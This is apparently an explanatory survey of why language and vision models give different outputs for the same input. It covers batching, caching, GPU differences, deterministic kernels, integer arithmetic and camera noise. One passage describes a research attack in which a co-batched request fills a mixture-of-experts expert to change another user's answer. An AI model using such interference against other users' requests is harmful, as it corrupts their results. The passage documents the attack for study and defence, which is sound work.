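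The effect was larger in models with quantized weights, which use fewer bits per number to save memory. For Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp, caching changed the output on 37% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 83% with four-bit weights. The special kernels for quantized weights appear to make the small differences larger. The rate fell to 33% when the four-bit weights were converted back to a 16-bit format and run with the ordinary 16-bit kernels, so the rounding of the weights was not the main cause.

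More variation did not measurably reduce accuracy. On 500 school-level mathematics problems, caching changed the text of 45% of the four-bit model's answers, but only 12 switched between right and wrong. The model solved 459 problems with caching and 453 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All these tests used models with 7 to 14 billion weights on consumer GPUs, so the percentages may not apply to large commercial services.

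### Changing the GPU

Running the same batch and software on a different GPU model can change an answer. GPUs differ in their number of processors and in the instructions they support, so the software may choose a different kernel or divide the work differently. The order in which tensor cores add numbers internally may also differ between GPUs, because NVIDIA does not specify it. Two GPUs may therefore produce different results even if each produces the same result on every run.

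Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of NVIDIA GPU (the A100 and the L40S), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The table shows results in the bfloat16 format on two mathematics tests, AIME'24 and MATH500. Each figure is a standard deviation across the 12 configurations, and the length figures are averaged over all the problems in a test.

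| Model | Accuracy, AIME'24 (points) | Accuracy, MATH500 (points) | Length, AIME'24 (tokens) | Length, MATH500 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 9,190 | 2,774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 9,349 | 4,015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 211 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 119 | 124 |

The paper's abstract reports up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. Both figures are standard deviations, so the gap between the highest and lowest results must be larger. The accuracy figure comes from AIME'24, which has only 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, so the standard deviation of 9.15 points is less than three problems. The same model varied by about one point on the 500 problems of MATH500. The reasoning models could also write up to 32,768 tokens, against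 2,048 for the others, so their answers could differ far more in length.

Outputs varied far less often at higher numerical precision. In bfloat16, between 78% and 100% of MATH500 problems produced at least two different texts across the 12 configurations. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant binary digits instead of eight, this fell to between 2% and 9%. The paper gives two figures for what appears to be the same model and test in 32-bit arithmetic, 2.2% in its main text and 5.8% in its appendix, but both are far below the 99.6% for that model in bfloat16.

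The study doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the type of GPU. Its breakdown by type measures the spread among configurations that use A100s and, separately, among those that use L40S chips, but not how far an A100's answers are from an L40S's. The spread was slightly larger on the A100. Using four GPUs instead of two generally increased the variation on the L40S but had no consistent effect on the A100. The results also don't support the study's explanation based on thread scheduling, since the 12 configurations could disagree with one another even if each were perfectly repeatable.

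### Which tokens are at risk?

Fu and colleagues measured how much token probabilities vary when the same question is processed in different batches. They put each of ten exam questions into a batch with other randomly chosen questions and repeated this 50 times for each setting. They tested four models on three NVIDIA GPUs and one Huawei chip, and compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step until the texts diverged. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, while about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

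The variation was largest for tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. The raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. With only two possible tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes the probability p of either token by about

p(1 − p)δ

If δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 changes by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 changes by only 0.1 percentage points. The variation was similar in size on all four chips and in versions of Google's Gemma 3 model with 270 million to 12 billion weights.

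The range from 0.1 to 0.9 matters most when the model samples. At temperature 0, far fewer tokens are at risk of changing. If the top token has a probability of 0.8, the next most likely token has at most 0.2, so the gap between their scores is at least ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4, which rounding seldom closes.

Yuan and colleagues report a near-tie between two words. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first run's probabilities correspond to a score gap of about 0.125, which is also the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the scores were in that range, a single rounding step would be enough to explain the flip.

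*Same Request, Different Answer* counted how often tokens flipped at different margins when its four-bit model switched between cached and freshly computed results:

| Margin between top two scores | Positions | Flips | Share that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 | 42% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 | 24% |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 | 8% |
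| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 | 0% |

At a margin of 3, the top token is about 20 times as likely as the second. Flips at margins above 0.3 result partly from the four-bit kernels. With 16-bit weights, half of the flips occurred at margins below 0.037.

The two studies of probabilities measured different kinds of variation. Fu and colleagues kept the hardware fixed and changed the other questions in the batch, and found more variation in larger batches. The questions' differing lengths may have changed how many tokens the GPU processed together. Yuan and colleagues compared different hardware at the same batch size, and found slightly less variation when that batch size was larger. Neither result means that one batch size is safer in general.

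### When other users' tokens change the route

Mixture-of-experts models can give different answers for a reason unrelated to rounding. Some of their layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few that score highest for it. This lets a model have many weights while using only some of them for each token.

If too many tokens choose one expert, it becomes a bottleneck while others stand idle. Designers can prevent this by giving every expert a fixed capacity. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), which applied the method to image models, sets the capacity at

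capacity = round(k × C × N / E)

where N is the number of tokens in the batch, E the number of experts, k the number of experts each token uses, and C an adjustable allowance for uneven demand. With 96 tokens, eight experts, two experts per token and C = 1, each expert can take 24 tokens. A token that finds its expert full skips it, and its numbers continue unchanged to the next layer.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* how limited expert capacity makes one request depend on another. Suppose two requests have two tokens each, all four tokens prefer expert A, and expert A has room for two. If the server assigns places in batch order, the first request takes both, and the second request's tokens must skip the expert or go to a different one. Reversing the order of the requests changes which one gets expert A. When each token uses two experts,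 even the first request can lose places to the second, because the server assigns every token's first choice before any second choices.

Here the output depends on the content of other requests as well as their number, and exact arithmetic would not prevent this. Three researchers at Google DeepMind tested the effect in what they describe as a toy experiment, using the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B with a capacity limit that it does not normally have. By filling an expert with tokens from other requests, they changed the model's most likely answer to 1 + 1 from 2 to 1. The probabilities of the two answers had started fairly close, at about 26% and 20%, and the attack failed when each expert could take at least half of the tokens in the batch.

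Whether current systems drop tokens depends on their design. Mixtral's default version drops none because it has no capacity limit. In 2024, Hayes and colleagues wrote that many models did limit capacity and assigned tokens in batch order. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes limits during inference so that overloaded experts do not delay the rest, which suggests that capacity limits are still attractive. One of its options drops the tokens with the lowest router scores instead of the last to arrive. Order then no longer matters, but whether a token is dropped still depends on which other tokens are present.

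The Feynman test used Qwen3-235B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Many copies of one prompt tend to go to the same experts, so a tight capacity limit would probably have caused differences that batch-invariant kernels could not remove. All 1,000 answers matched, which is some indirect evidence that this set-up dropped no tokens. Outsiders generally cannot tell whether closed commercial models drop tokens.

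### When is thread scheduling the cause?

Thread scheduling can change a result when a kernel combines numbers in the order they arrive, as in the graph networks of the previous section. In language models, this is mainly a problem during training. The only common language-model operation that Thinking Machines identifies as slow without atomic additions is the backward pass of attention, which training uses to work out how to adjust the weights.

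Thinking Machines notes that most, but not all, common matrix-multiplication routines give identical results when rerun on the same input, so identical inference runs could still differ. Its claim that varying load is the main cause of differing answers at nearly all language-model services is based on open software. A commercial provider could use private kernels that contain atomic additions, and its customers would have no way of knowing.

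An operator can separate the causes by repeatedly sending one request at temperature 0 to an otherwise idle server, with the same software and an empty cache each time. If the answers differ, a thread race is a likely explanation. If they match on the idle server but differ under load, the more likely cause is the changing batch or, in some mixture-of-experts models, competition for experts.

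## How can the computation be made repeatable, and at what cost?

Engineers can make a model's arithmetic repeatable by fixing the order of its additions, or by using arithmetic in which the order doesn't matter. Some remedies give identical results only on one machine with the same batch, some at any batch size, and a few on any GPU model. Stronger guarantees usually slow the system, because GPU software gets much of its speed from varying the order of additions to suit each situation.

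### On one machine

A random seed fixes the numbers that the sampler draws. It has no effect on the arithmetic behind the scores, and on a server it may not even fix the draws. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about the open-source serving program SGLang, PyTorch's usual sampling function gives results that vary with batching. SGLang's replacement uses the request's own seed to compute a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each token i. It then picks the token with the highest value of

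zᵢ / T − ln(−ln uᵢ)

where zᵢ is the token's score and T the temperature. Each token keeps the probability that ordinary sampling would give it, but other requests cannot affect the draw.

Deterministic framework settings deal with thread races. PyTorch's `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` selects versions of operations that give repeatable results and raises an error if no such version exists. That setting is often not enough. To make training repeat exactly, LMSYS also had to set options for NVIDIA's matrix library and for the library that combines results from several GPUs, and to use an older version of its attention software. Yuan and colleagues warn that outputs can still vary with the PyTorch setting on. It does not control the batch size, for example.

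Framework settings also don't apply to every kernel. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, disabled TF32, a reduced-precision format, in PyTorch. Kernels written in Triton, a separate GPU programming language, still used it by default.

A new software release may add numbers in a different order, so developers can pin versions, which means installing the same releases every time. But the version list doesn't show which code ran. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) configured ONNX Runtime, a program for running trained models, to use one set of kernels, but it ran a different set without reporting an error. They recommend checking the record of each run instead of trusting the configuration.

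Autotuning is another source of variation. An autotuner times several versions of a kernel on the local machine and keeps the fastest, so a small timing difference can change the arithmetic. When Cooper and colleagues repeated one search three times on the same A100, the selected version changed for one of nine matrix shapes. The versions can instead be chosen in advance. On the eight shapes that real models use, the fixed choice took 1.4% longer than the fastest version at the median and 21.9% longer at worst.

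With these measures, a server that processes the same batches on the same machine should produce the same bits, but a change in load can still change an answer by changing the batches.

### At any batch size

The simplest way to remove the effect of load is to process each request alone, but this wastes most of the GPU's capacity. Batch-invariant kernels allow batching but add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

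For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines used one compiled configuration, with a single tile size and tensor-core instruction, for every matrix shape. This is inefficient for small batches because an instruction built for 256 rows does mostly useless work on 32, and without split-K many processors may be idle. Thinking Machines measured a performance loss of about 20% against NVIDIA's standard library. *LLM-42* reports a larger loss for the same kernels on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where peak speed fell by 63%, from 527 to 194 trillion operations per second. Neither figure is a general estimate of the slowdown from batch invariance, because the kernels were not heavily optimised and *LLM-42* promotes a competing method.

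Attention needs a different fix, because it would be very slow in a long conversation if one processor had to add up all the earlier tokens. Thinking Machines fixed the size of each group of tokens instead of the number of groups. With 1,000 earlier tokens and a group size of 256, there are always three groups of 256 and one of 232. A busier GPU processes fewer groups at once, but the groups stay the same. The server must also store the results for new tokens alongside the old ones before attention starts, so that both fall into the same groups.

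Servers often cut long prompts into pieces, and a cut in the middle of a group would change the sums again. LMSYS gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts on a server that handles up to 8,192 tokens at a time, in groups of 2,048. Normally the server would first process the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, which splits a group. In deterministic mode, it takes only 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for later.

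Thinking Machines timed the whole system on 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B, with answers of about 100 tokens. The ordinary version of vLLM, another open-source serving program, took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42.

Both vLLM and SGLang now include a deterministic mode. The vLLM documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as a beta feature that works on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards and on some AMD and Intel chips. The developers have tested it on several dozen models, including large mixture-of-experts models, but it does not yet cover some unusual layer sizes when several GPUs share a model. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, its mode is off by default and uses different attention software on different GPU generations, so an answer may still change when the operator moves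 to a new GPU.

Two later papers measured the cost of these modes while presenting cheaper alternatives. *BlockLock* (2026) tested vLLM on groups of four requests. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, tested both programs on larger models that ran across four GPUs. The published slowdowns range widely:

| Measured by | Program and model | Slowdown in deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | vLLM, Qwen3-8B | total time 1.6 to 2.1 times as long |
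| LMSYS | SGLang, Qwen3-8B | total time 1.24 to 1.55 times as long |
| *LLM-42* | SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second |
| *BlockLock* | vLLM, Qwen3-8B and 14B | more than twice the latency |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B | 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per output token |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM, same two models | 2.83 to 10.3 times as long per output token |

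The tests used different hardware, workloads and software versions, so their results can't be used to rank the two programs. The last four rows also come from researchers who recommend a rival method. Even so, the 34% average slowdown that LMSYS reported for a small model on one GPU is not a reliable estimate for a large model served on several GPUs.

Xin and colleagues argue that most of this slowdown is avoidable. Many fast kernels are batch-invariant on their own, and the results change because the server chooses between kernels according to the batch. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that determine this choice and holds them constant. With Detent, time per output token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the ordinary server. But the constants must suit the workload, because the server could take 4.17 times as long with constants tuned for a different type of traffic. Retuning can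 also change the output bits, so an operator has to record the constants along with the software version.

Other systems keep the ordinary kernels, most of which are position-invariant, and pad each batch to a constant size. *CoRun* does this, with special handling for exceptions such as how attention splits its sums during text generation. *BlockLock* reports only 5.4% to 6.9% added latency, but with just four requests in each group.

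Repeatability may bring little benefit to ordinary users. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school-level mathematics problems. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own scored answers, benefits more from repeatability, because the program that generates the answers and the one that trains on them may round numbers differently. In one experiment by Thinking Machines, this mismatch made training collapse partway through, and training ran smoothly once the two programs' results matched bit for bit. A standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

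### Fast decoding with a repeatable check

*LLM-42* lets the server generate text in the ordinary, variable way and corrects it afterwards. For a request that needs a repeatable answer, the procedure is as follows:

1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it into arbitrary batches, so the first token of the answer is repeatable.
2. It generates the next few dozen tokens at full speed, alongside whatever other requests are present.
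3. The same model then processes those tokens again in a single pass. This pass always has the same size, so it adds numbers in the same order on every run.
4. The server compares the two sets of tokens. If they all match, it sends them to the user.
5. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the token from the checking pass at that point, discards the rest and resumes from there.

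The check is much faster than generation because the model can process many known tokens in parallel. It also replaces the intermediate results that the server stored during the fast phase, because tiny differences in them could change a later token even if all earlier tokens had matched. Every check yields at least one new token, so the procedure cannot get stuck.

Checking only a few tokens at a time uses the GPU poorly, but checking many means discarding more work after a mismatch. The server had to recompute 6.8% of tokens with 32 tokens per check and 46% with 256. *LLM-42* therefore checks short stretches from several requests together, for example 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

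The main advantage of *LLM-42* is that it does extra work only for the requests that need repeatable answers. In one test with 11 simultaneous requests, the ordinary server produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the entire batch to 415 tokens per second, while *LLM-42* produced 911. When every request needed a repeatable answer, *LLM-42* was faster than SGLang's mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. These tests used one model with eight billion weights, and the guarantee applies only to servers with the same type of GPU.

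### Across GPU models

An operator who wants the same answers on several GPU models can either make the rounding differences so small that they rarely change the answer or avoid the unspecified arithmetic of tensor cores.

Running everything in 32-bit arithmetic makes flips rare but doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast to reduce the differences with less memory. It stores the weights of the linear layers (those that multiply by a weight matrix) in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits one layer at a time, just before use. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference, and fewer than 3.4% of problems gave different texts across the combinations of GPUs and batch sizes tested.

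More precision reduces flips without ever eliminating them. Cooper and colleagues measured the margin between the top two tokens at 2.6 million positions. For small x, the share of positions with a margin below x was roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. If moving to another GPU changes the margin by Δ, the chance of a flip at one token is about

p ≈ ½ρ|Δ|

The factor of one half is there because only a change in one direction narrows the gap. In ordinary bfloat16 arithmetic, the median change was 0.063. With ρ = 0.1, p is about 0.3%, and a 300-token answer has about a 61% chance of at least one flip. Since p is proportional to the size of the change, greater precision reduces flips proportionally. LayerCast reduces the change to around 0.00002, which lowers the chance for a 300-token answer to about 0.03%, though an answer of 10,000 tokens still has about a 1% chance.

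Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse to remove the differences in the linear layers, which do most of a language model's arithmetic. Instead of tensor cores, it uses the GPU's ordinary multiply-and-add instruction, whose rounding follows the IEEE 754 standard. It chooses how to divide each sum and in what order to add the parts from the shape of the matrices alone, without autotuning or atomic additions. The linear layers gave bit-identical outputs on the A100, L40S and H100 in all seven test cases, while with LayerCast no case matched on all three.

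The two systems also ran complete models on four sets of test questions. Cooper and colleagues compared both with ordinary bfloat16 inference:

| Measure | Ordinary bfloat16 | LayerCast | ReproFuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with different text on at least two of the three GPUs | 31% to 100% | 0% to 0.51% | 0% to 0.08% |
| Positions with identical margins, A100 and L40S | not given | 4.0% | 98.4% |
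| Positions with identical margins, H100 and the other two | not given | 2.3% | 9.6% |

The last row shows the limit of the guarantee, which does not cover attention, normalisation or the sampler. The H100 runs different software for these parts, so its margins differed from the other GPUs' at about 90% of positions, even though the linear layers matched exactly. The differences were tiny. Only one problem in the evaluation produced different text, and its final answer did not change. Attention in the model's first layer caused the different text by turning a very small margin into an exact tie on the H100.

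ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 1.43 times faster than LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times faster on the L40S. LayerCast writes a 32-bit copy of each weight matrix to memory and reads it back, whereas ReproFuse reads the 16-bit weights and converts them inside the processor. Neither system matches the speed of ordinary inference on tensor cores. In tests of single multiplications, ReproFuse's standard arithmetic was a median of 2.4 times slower than tensor cores for text generation and 5.6 times slower for processing prompts. Its results are batch-invariant only up to 64 rows, because it switches to another configuration for larger batches.

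Some developers want exact agreement across an even wider range of hardware. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents the training of a language model, offers a tool that lets outsiders recheck any training step on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips, or ordinary x86 and ARM processors.

### Integer arithmetic in embedded systems

Many embedded systems use eight-bit integers to save time and memory, and this can also make their outputs repeatable. Integer addition gives the same total in any order unless the total overflows, meaning that it becomes too large for the space reserved for it. A quantized network represents each number x by an integer q, with

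x ≈ s(q − z)

where s is a scale and z is the integer that stands for zero. The processor multiplies pairs of integers and adds the products exactly. It rounds only afterwards, when it converts each total back to eight bits for the next layer.

The product of two signed eight-bit integers is at most 16,384, so the processor can add 131,071 such products in a 32-bit total without overflow. Sums in common image networks have far fewer terms.

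Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, of Capicú Technologies, tested this on four Raspberry Pi computers with three designs of ARM processor. A small image classifier in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gave matching outputs on all four computers as long as the kernels came from the same backend, the part of the software that supplies them. When they changed the backend on one computer, all 1,000 outputs changed, although none of the predicted labels did. The classifier's eight-bit version gave identical outputs in every combination they tried. Two larger eight-bit image networks also gave identical outputs for 500 images each on two of the computers, although the processors used different multiplication instructions.

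The result doesn't hold on every processor. Some x86 chips add pairs of products in 16 bits before adding them to the 32-bit total, and they clip any sum above 32,767 to that value. Two products of 255 × 127 add up to 64,770, which these chips would clip but a chip that uses a wider total would not. Keeping the weights between −64 and 63 avoids the problem, since 2 × 255 × 64 is 32,640, but it leaves fewer distinct values for each weight.

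Quantized weights alone don't guarantee repeatability either. The four-bit language model in the study of caching varied more than its 16-bit version. For results to repeat exactly, every sum whose order can change must stay in integers. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) applies this to a language model and reports identical scores on ARM and x86 processors. Its inference engine also reproduced its results exactly with one thread and with sixteen. The paper compares the engine's speed only with its own slow reference version, so it doesn't show how fast exact integer arithmetic is compared with optimised floating-point software.

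Converting a network to integers also changes the model. When an image-segmentation network was tested on one image, the integer engine produced the same 65,536-pixel mask as the floating-point version, but the raw scores differed by up to 0.049. Developers therefore need to test the integer version, because results from the original may not apply to it.

### Fixed schedules and fixed code

Floating-point arithmetic is also repeatable on a statically scheduled accelerator, such as Groq's chip, which performs every operation in a fixed order. The same compiled program always gives the same result, but recompiling it or running the model on a GPU may change the order in which numbers are added.

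Very small processors can get the same effect from ordinary code. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) describes a C program that runs a small neural network for recognising human activities. The program produced bit-equivalent predictions on an 8-bit and a 16-bit microcontroller. It does floating-point arithmetic in software, so it doesn't depend on how each chip's hardware rounds numbers. This is slow, but the 16-bit chip used only 65% of the 20 milliseconds available for each sensor reading.

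The researchers tried a version of that network that used 16-bit integers throughout, but abandoned it, partly because the weights varied in size by a factor of about 10,000 and a single scale could not represent them all well.

### Repeatable errors

A repeatable system also repeats its mistakes. Qwen3-4B solved 93.93% of 1,319 school-level mathematics problems with ReproFuse, the same score as with LayerCast. On a given GPU, the model will fail the same roughly 80 problems every time.

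Fixing the exact order of additions also doesn't protect against small changes in the input. The standard prompt template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date, which most users never see. When Cooper and colleagues' tests ran over two calendar days, the change of date alone caused up to 37.6% of problems to produce different text on different GPUs, both with ReproFuse and with ordinary inference. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure the effect of the hardware.

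## Why do two readings of the same scene get different outputs?

A camera pointed at a motionless scene records slightly different numbers in every frame. The input x in y = F(x, θ, s, c, r) therefore changes from frame to frame, and that alone can change the output y, even when the model's arithmetic repeats exactly.

### Where the noise comes from

Light reaches a sensor as photons, which arrive at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies from frame to frame with a standard deviation of √N. A bright pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 1%, and a dark one that collects 100 varies by about 10%. The sensor's electronics add thermal noise. Cameras amplify weak signals by a factor called gain, and *TaCOS* (2024), a method for choosing camera settings by simulation, models the variance of the thermal noise as growing with the square of the gain.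 Night images are noisier because pixels collect fewer photons and cameras use more gain.

Vibration shifts or blurs the picture. Lamps that run on mains electricity flicker, so their brightness differs between successive frames. Automatic exposure can make a local change affect the whole image. For example, when a headlight enters one corner, the camera may reduce the exposure, darkening a pedestrian in another corner.

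An image signal processor then turns the raw sensor readings into a viewable picture by filling in missing colours, correcting the white balance and reducing noise. According to *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025), hardware versions are typically proprietary black boxes with few adjustable settings. Experts traditionally tune them by eye and with measures of image quality, and the resulting settings may not suit a model that analyses the pictures.

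The last step, JPEG compression, divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. A tiny change in one pixel can move a strength to the next rounded value, which alters the whole block.

Hu and Prakash call a system with noisy inputs probabilistic, because its outputs form a distribution around a mean.

### The chance of a flip

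For a linear model that chooses between two classes, the margin is

g(x) = w·x + b

where x is the list of pixel values, w is the difference between the two classes' weights and b is a constant. The model picks the first class when g is positive. Let m be the margin on a noise-free image, with m > 0, and suppose that noise adds an independent Gaussian (bell-curve) error with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The error in the margin is w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w_dε_d. The variances of independent errors add up, so the total variance is σ²(w₁² + … + w_d²), or σ²‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A sum of independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian. The decision flips when this error falls below −m, so

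P(flip) = Φ(−m / (σ‖w‖))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

If m = 0.3 and σ‖w‖ = 0.15, the probability is Φ(−2), or about 2.3% per frame. At 30 frames a second, that is about 0.7 wrong frames per second. Doubling the margin to 0.6 reduces the probability to Φ(−4), or about 0.003%, which is one wrong frame about every 18 minutes. Sensor noise usually matters far more here than rounding, which changed the outputs of the graph network described earlier by only a few parts in a million.

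A deep network is not linear, but for very small noise its margin changes almost linearly, so an engineer can replace w with the gradient, which lists how fast the margin changes with each pixel. This approximation can fail even for changes that people barely notice. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, whether an image contained two monarch butterflies. Shifting the image two pixels to the left changed the answer from yes to no. When they tried other shifts, the probability of "yes" jumped sharply instead of drifting slightly across 50%. A shift is not independent pixel noise, but the jumps are a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from the gradient.

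### Five phones in front of one screen

*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) measured the combined effect of these causes on real phones. The researchers mounted five phones in a darkened room, facing a computer screen that displayed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks. The phones took 68,125 photographs from five angles. The researchers ran every photograph through MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, with the same weights.

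A picture counted as unstable if at least one phone's photograph of it got a correct label and at least one got a clearly wrong label. This measure leaves out disagreements between two wrong labels, so it understates how often the outputs differed. Between 14% and 17% of pictures were unstable, although accuracy was similar on all five phones. Two photographs from the same phone could also get different labels. A Samsung Galaxy S10 that nobody touched took two photographs about a second apart, and the model labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble".

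The researchers then changed one part of the chain at a time:

| What differed | Unstable images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The phone | 14% to 17% | 59% to 64% |
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 7.6% | 54.0% to 54.5% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 9.7% | 53.9% to 55.2% |
| Image processing (two programs) | 14.1% | 50.0% to 54.8% |
| Processor and operating system | 0.64% | not given |

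The rows come from separate tests, so they do not add up to the total. The tests of compression and image processing used raw photographs from only two of the phones. Since no phone gave full access to its image signal processor, Cidon and colleagues used Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick as stand-ins. The 14.1% is therefore evidence that different processing can cause this much instability, but it does not measure how much the phones' own processors cause.

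Most of these flips don't show up in overall accuracy because they occur in both directions and cancel out. The image-processing figures imply that the model was right on about 9.5% of images only with ImageMagick and on about 4.7% only with Photoshop. Its accuracy therefore differed by only 4.8 points between the two programs, although 14.1% of its answers changed between right and wrong.

For the last row, the researchers sent identical image files to five other phones. A Huawei and a Xiaomi phone produced matching results that differed slightly from those of the other three. The difference came from how these two phones decoded JPEG files, which changed the pixels before the model ran. With PNG files, which store pixels exactly, no label changed between right and wrong on any phone.

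Two of the three remedies did not change the model. Taking raw photographs and converting them all with the same program reduced instability by an average of 11.5%, but only two of the five phones could save raw images. Accepting an answer if the correct label was among the model's top three choices reduced instability by about 30%, but this suits a search tool better than a system that controls a brake. The third remedy was to retrain the model.

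### Measurements on newer models

The phone study's model was right on only about three pictures in five, so its estimate of the size of the effect is now mainly of historical interest. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, tested much more capable models on illustrated physics questions. They made 15 random variants of each picture by brightening or darkening it by 0.45 to 0.65 photographic stops, which multiplies or divides the light by about 1.4 to 1.6. The answer changed on at least one variant for 9.6% of questions with GPT-5.5 and 21.7% with Claude Opus 4.8. Two smaller open-weight models were less stable, at 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B.

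These rates would be lower with fewer variants, so they are not the chance of a flip on a single photograph. Jung and colleagues ran the open-weight models with sampling off and deterministic kernels. When they repeated one complete test, all 1,040 outputs matched. They report no such check for the two commercial models, so some of those models' flips may come from variation on the server rather than in the picture.

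They also tested the open-weight models on other kinds of image and other changes. The table gives the share of images for which they found at least one variant that changed the answer:

| Images | Change | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions | White balance | 44.3% | 60.6% |
| Physics questions | Two rounds of JPEG compression | 43.6% | 66.4% |
| Robot scenes | Exposure | 19.1% | 26.3% |
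| Robot scenes | Smudged lens | 15.4% | 27.0% |
| Robot scenes | Motion blur | 16.8% | 33.0% |
| Medical images | Brightness and contrast | 58.3% | 51.0% |
| Medical images | Defocus | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Medical images | Rotation of 1.5° to 4° | 57.3% | 63.0% |

As with rounding differences, the models' written reasoning usually diverged where the top two tokens had similar probabilities. But the margin on the original image barely predicted which images would get a different answer. A developer therefore cannot assume that a confident answer on one photograph will be repeated on the next photograph of the same scene.

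Pixel shifts, which resemble the effect of vibration, also affect commercial models. Rosenfeld and colleagues moved images sideways by up to 16 pixels. At least one shift changed the answer for 19% of images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a single shift changed it about 8% and 7% of the time, respectively. Both models are several generations old.

Models are this sensitive partly because they retain information about how a picture was made. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 visual encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. With some encoders, a simple classifier could use those numbers to identify which of six levels of JPEG compression a picture had, with more than 80% accuracy. When such traces are strong, a change in compression can bring a picture's numbers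 closer to those of examples from the wrong class.

Laboratory flip rates depend heavily on the set-up. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, photographed 20 printed pictures under five levels of light. With automatic exposure, average accuracy ranged from 54% to 88% depending only on the size of the print and the camera's zoom. Picking the best manual exposure for each picture and model afterwards raised accuracy to between 79% and 96%, so for a substantial minority of pictures the exposure alone determined whether the answer was right. The phone study used photographs of a screen, so its figures of 14% to 17% may not apply to real bottles and bags.

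### Flicker in video

In video, a change in the model's output between frames appears as flicker. The model misses an object for a frame or two, or briefly labels a patch of road "building". *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (Jamwal, 2026) measured this flicker in drone video, using models that label every pixel. In one sequence of 20 sampled frames, SegFormer changed the label of 25% of pixels from one frame to the next, and SegEarth-OV changed 16%.

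Much of this could be due to the drone's movement, since a pixel that showed a roof in one frame may show a street in the next. Jamwal therefore used depth maps and camera positions to match points on the ground. Across five scenes, the rate for SegEarth-OV fell only from 30% to 26%. The remaining changes partly reflect differences in viewpoint and scale, as well as sensor noise, and they come from 100 frames in total.

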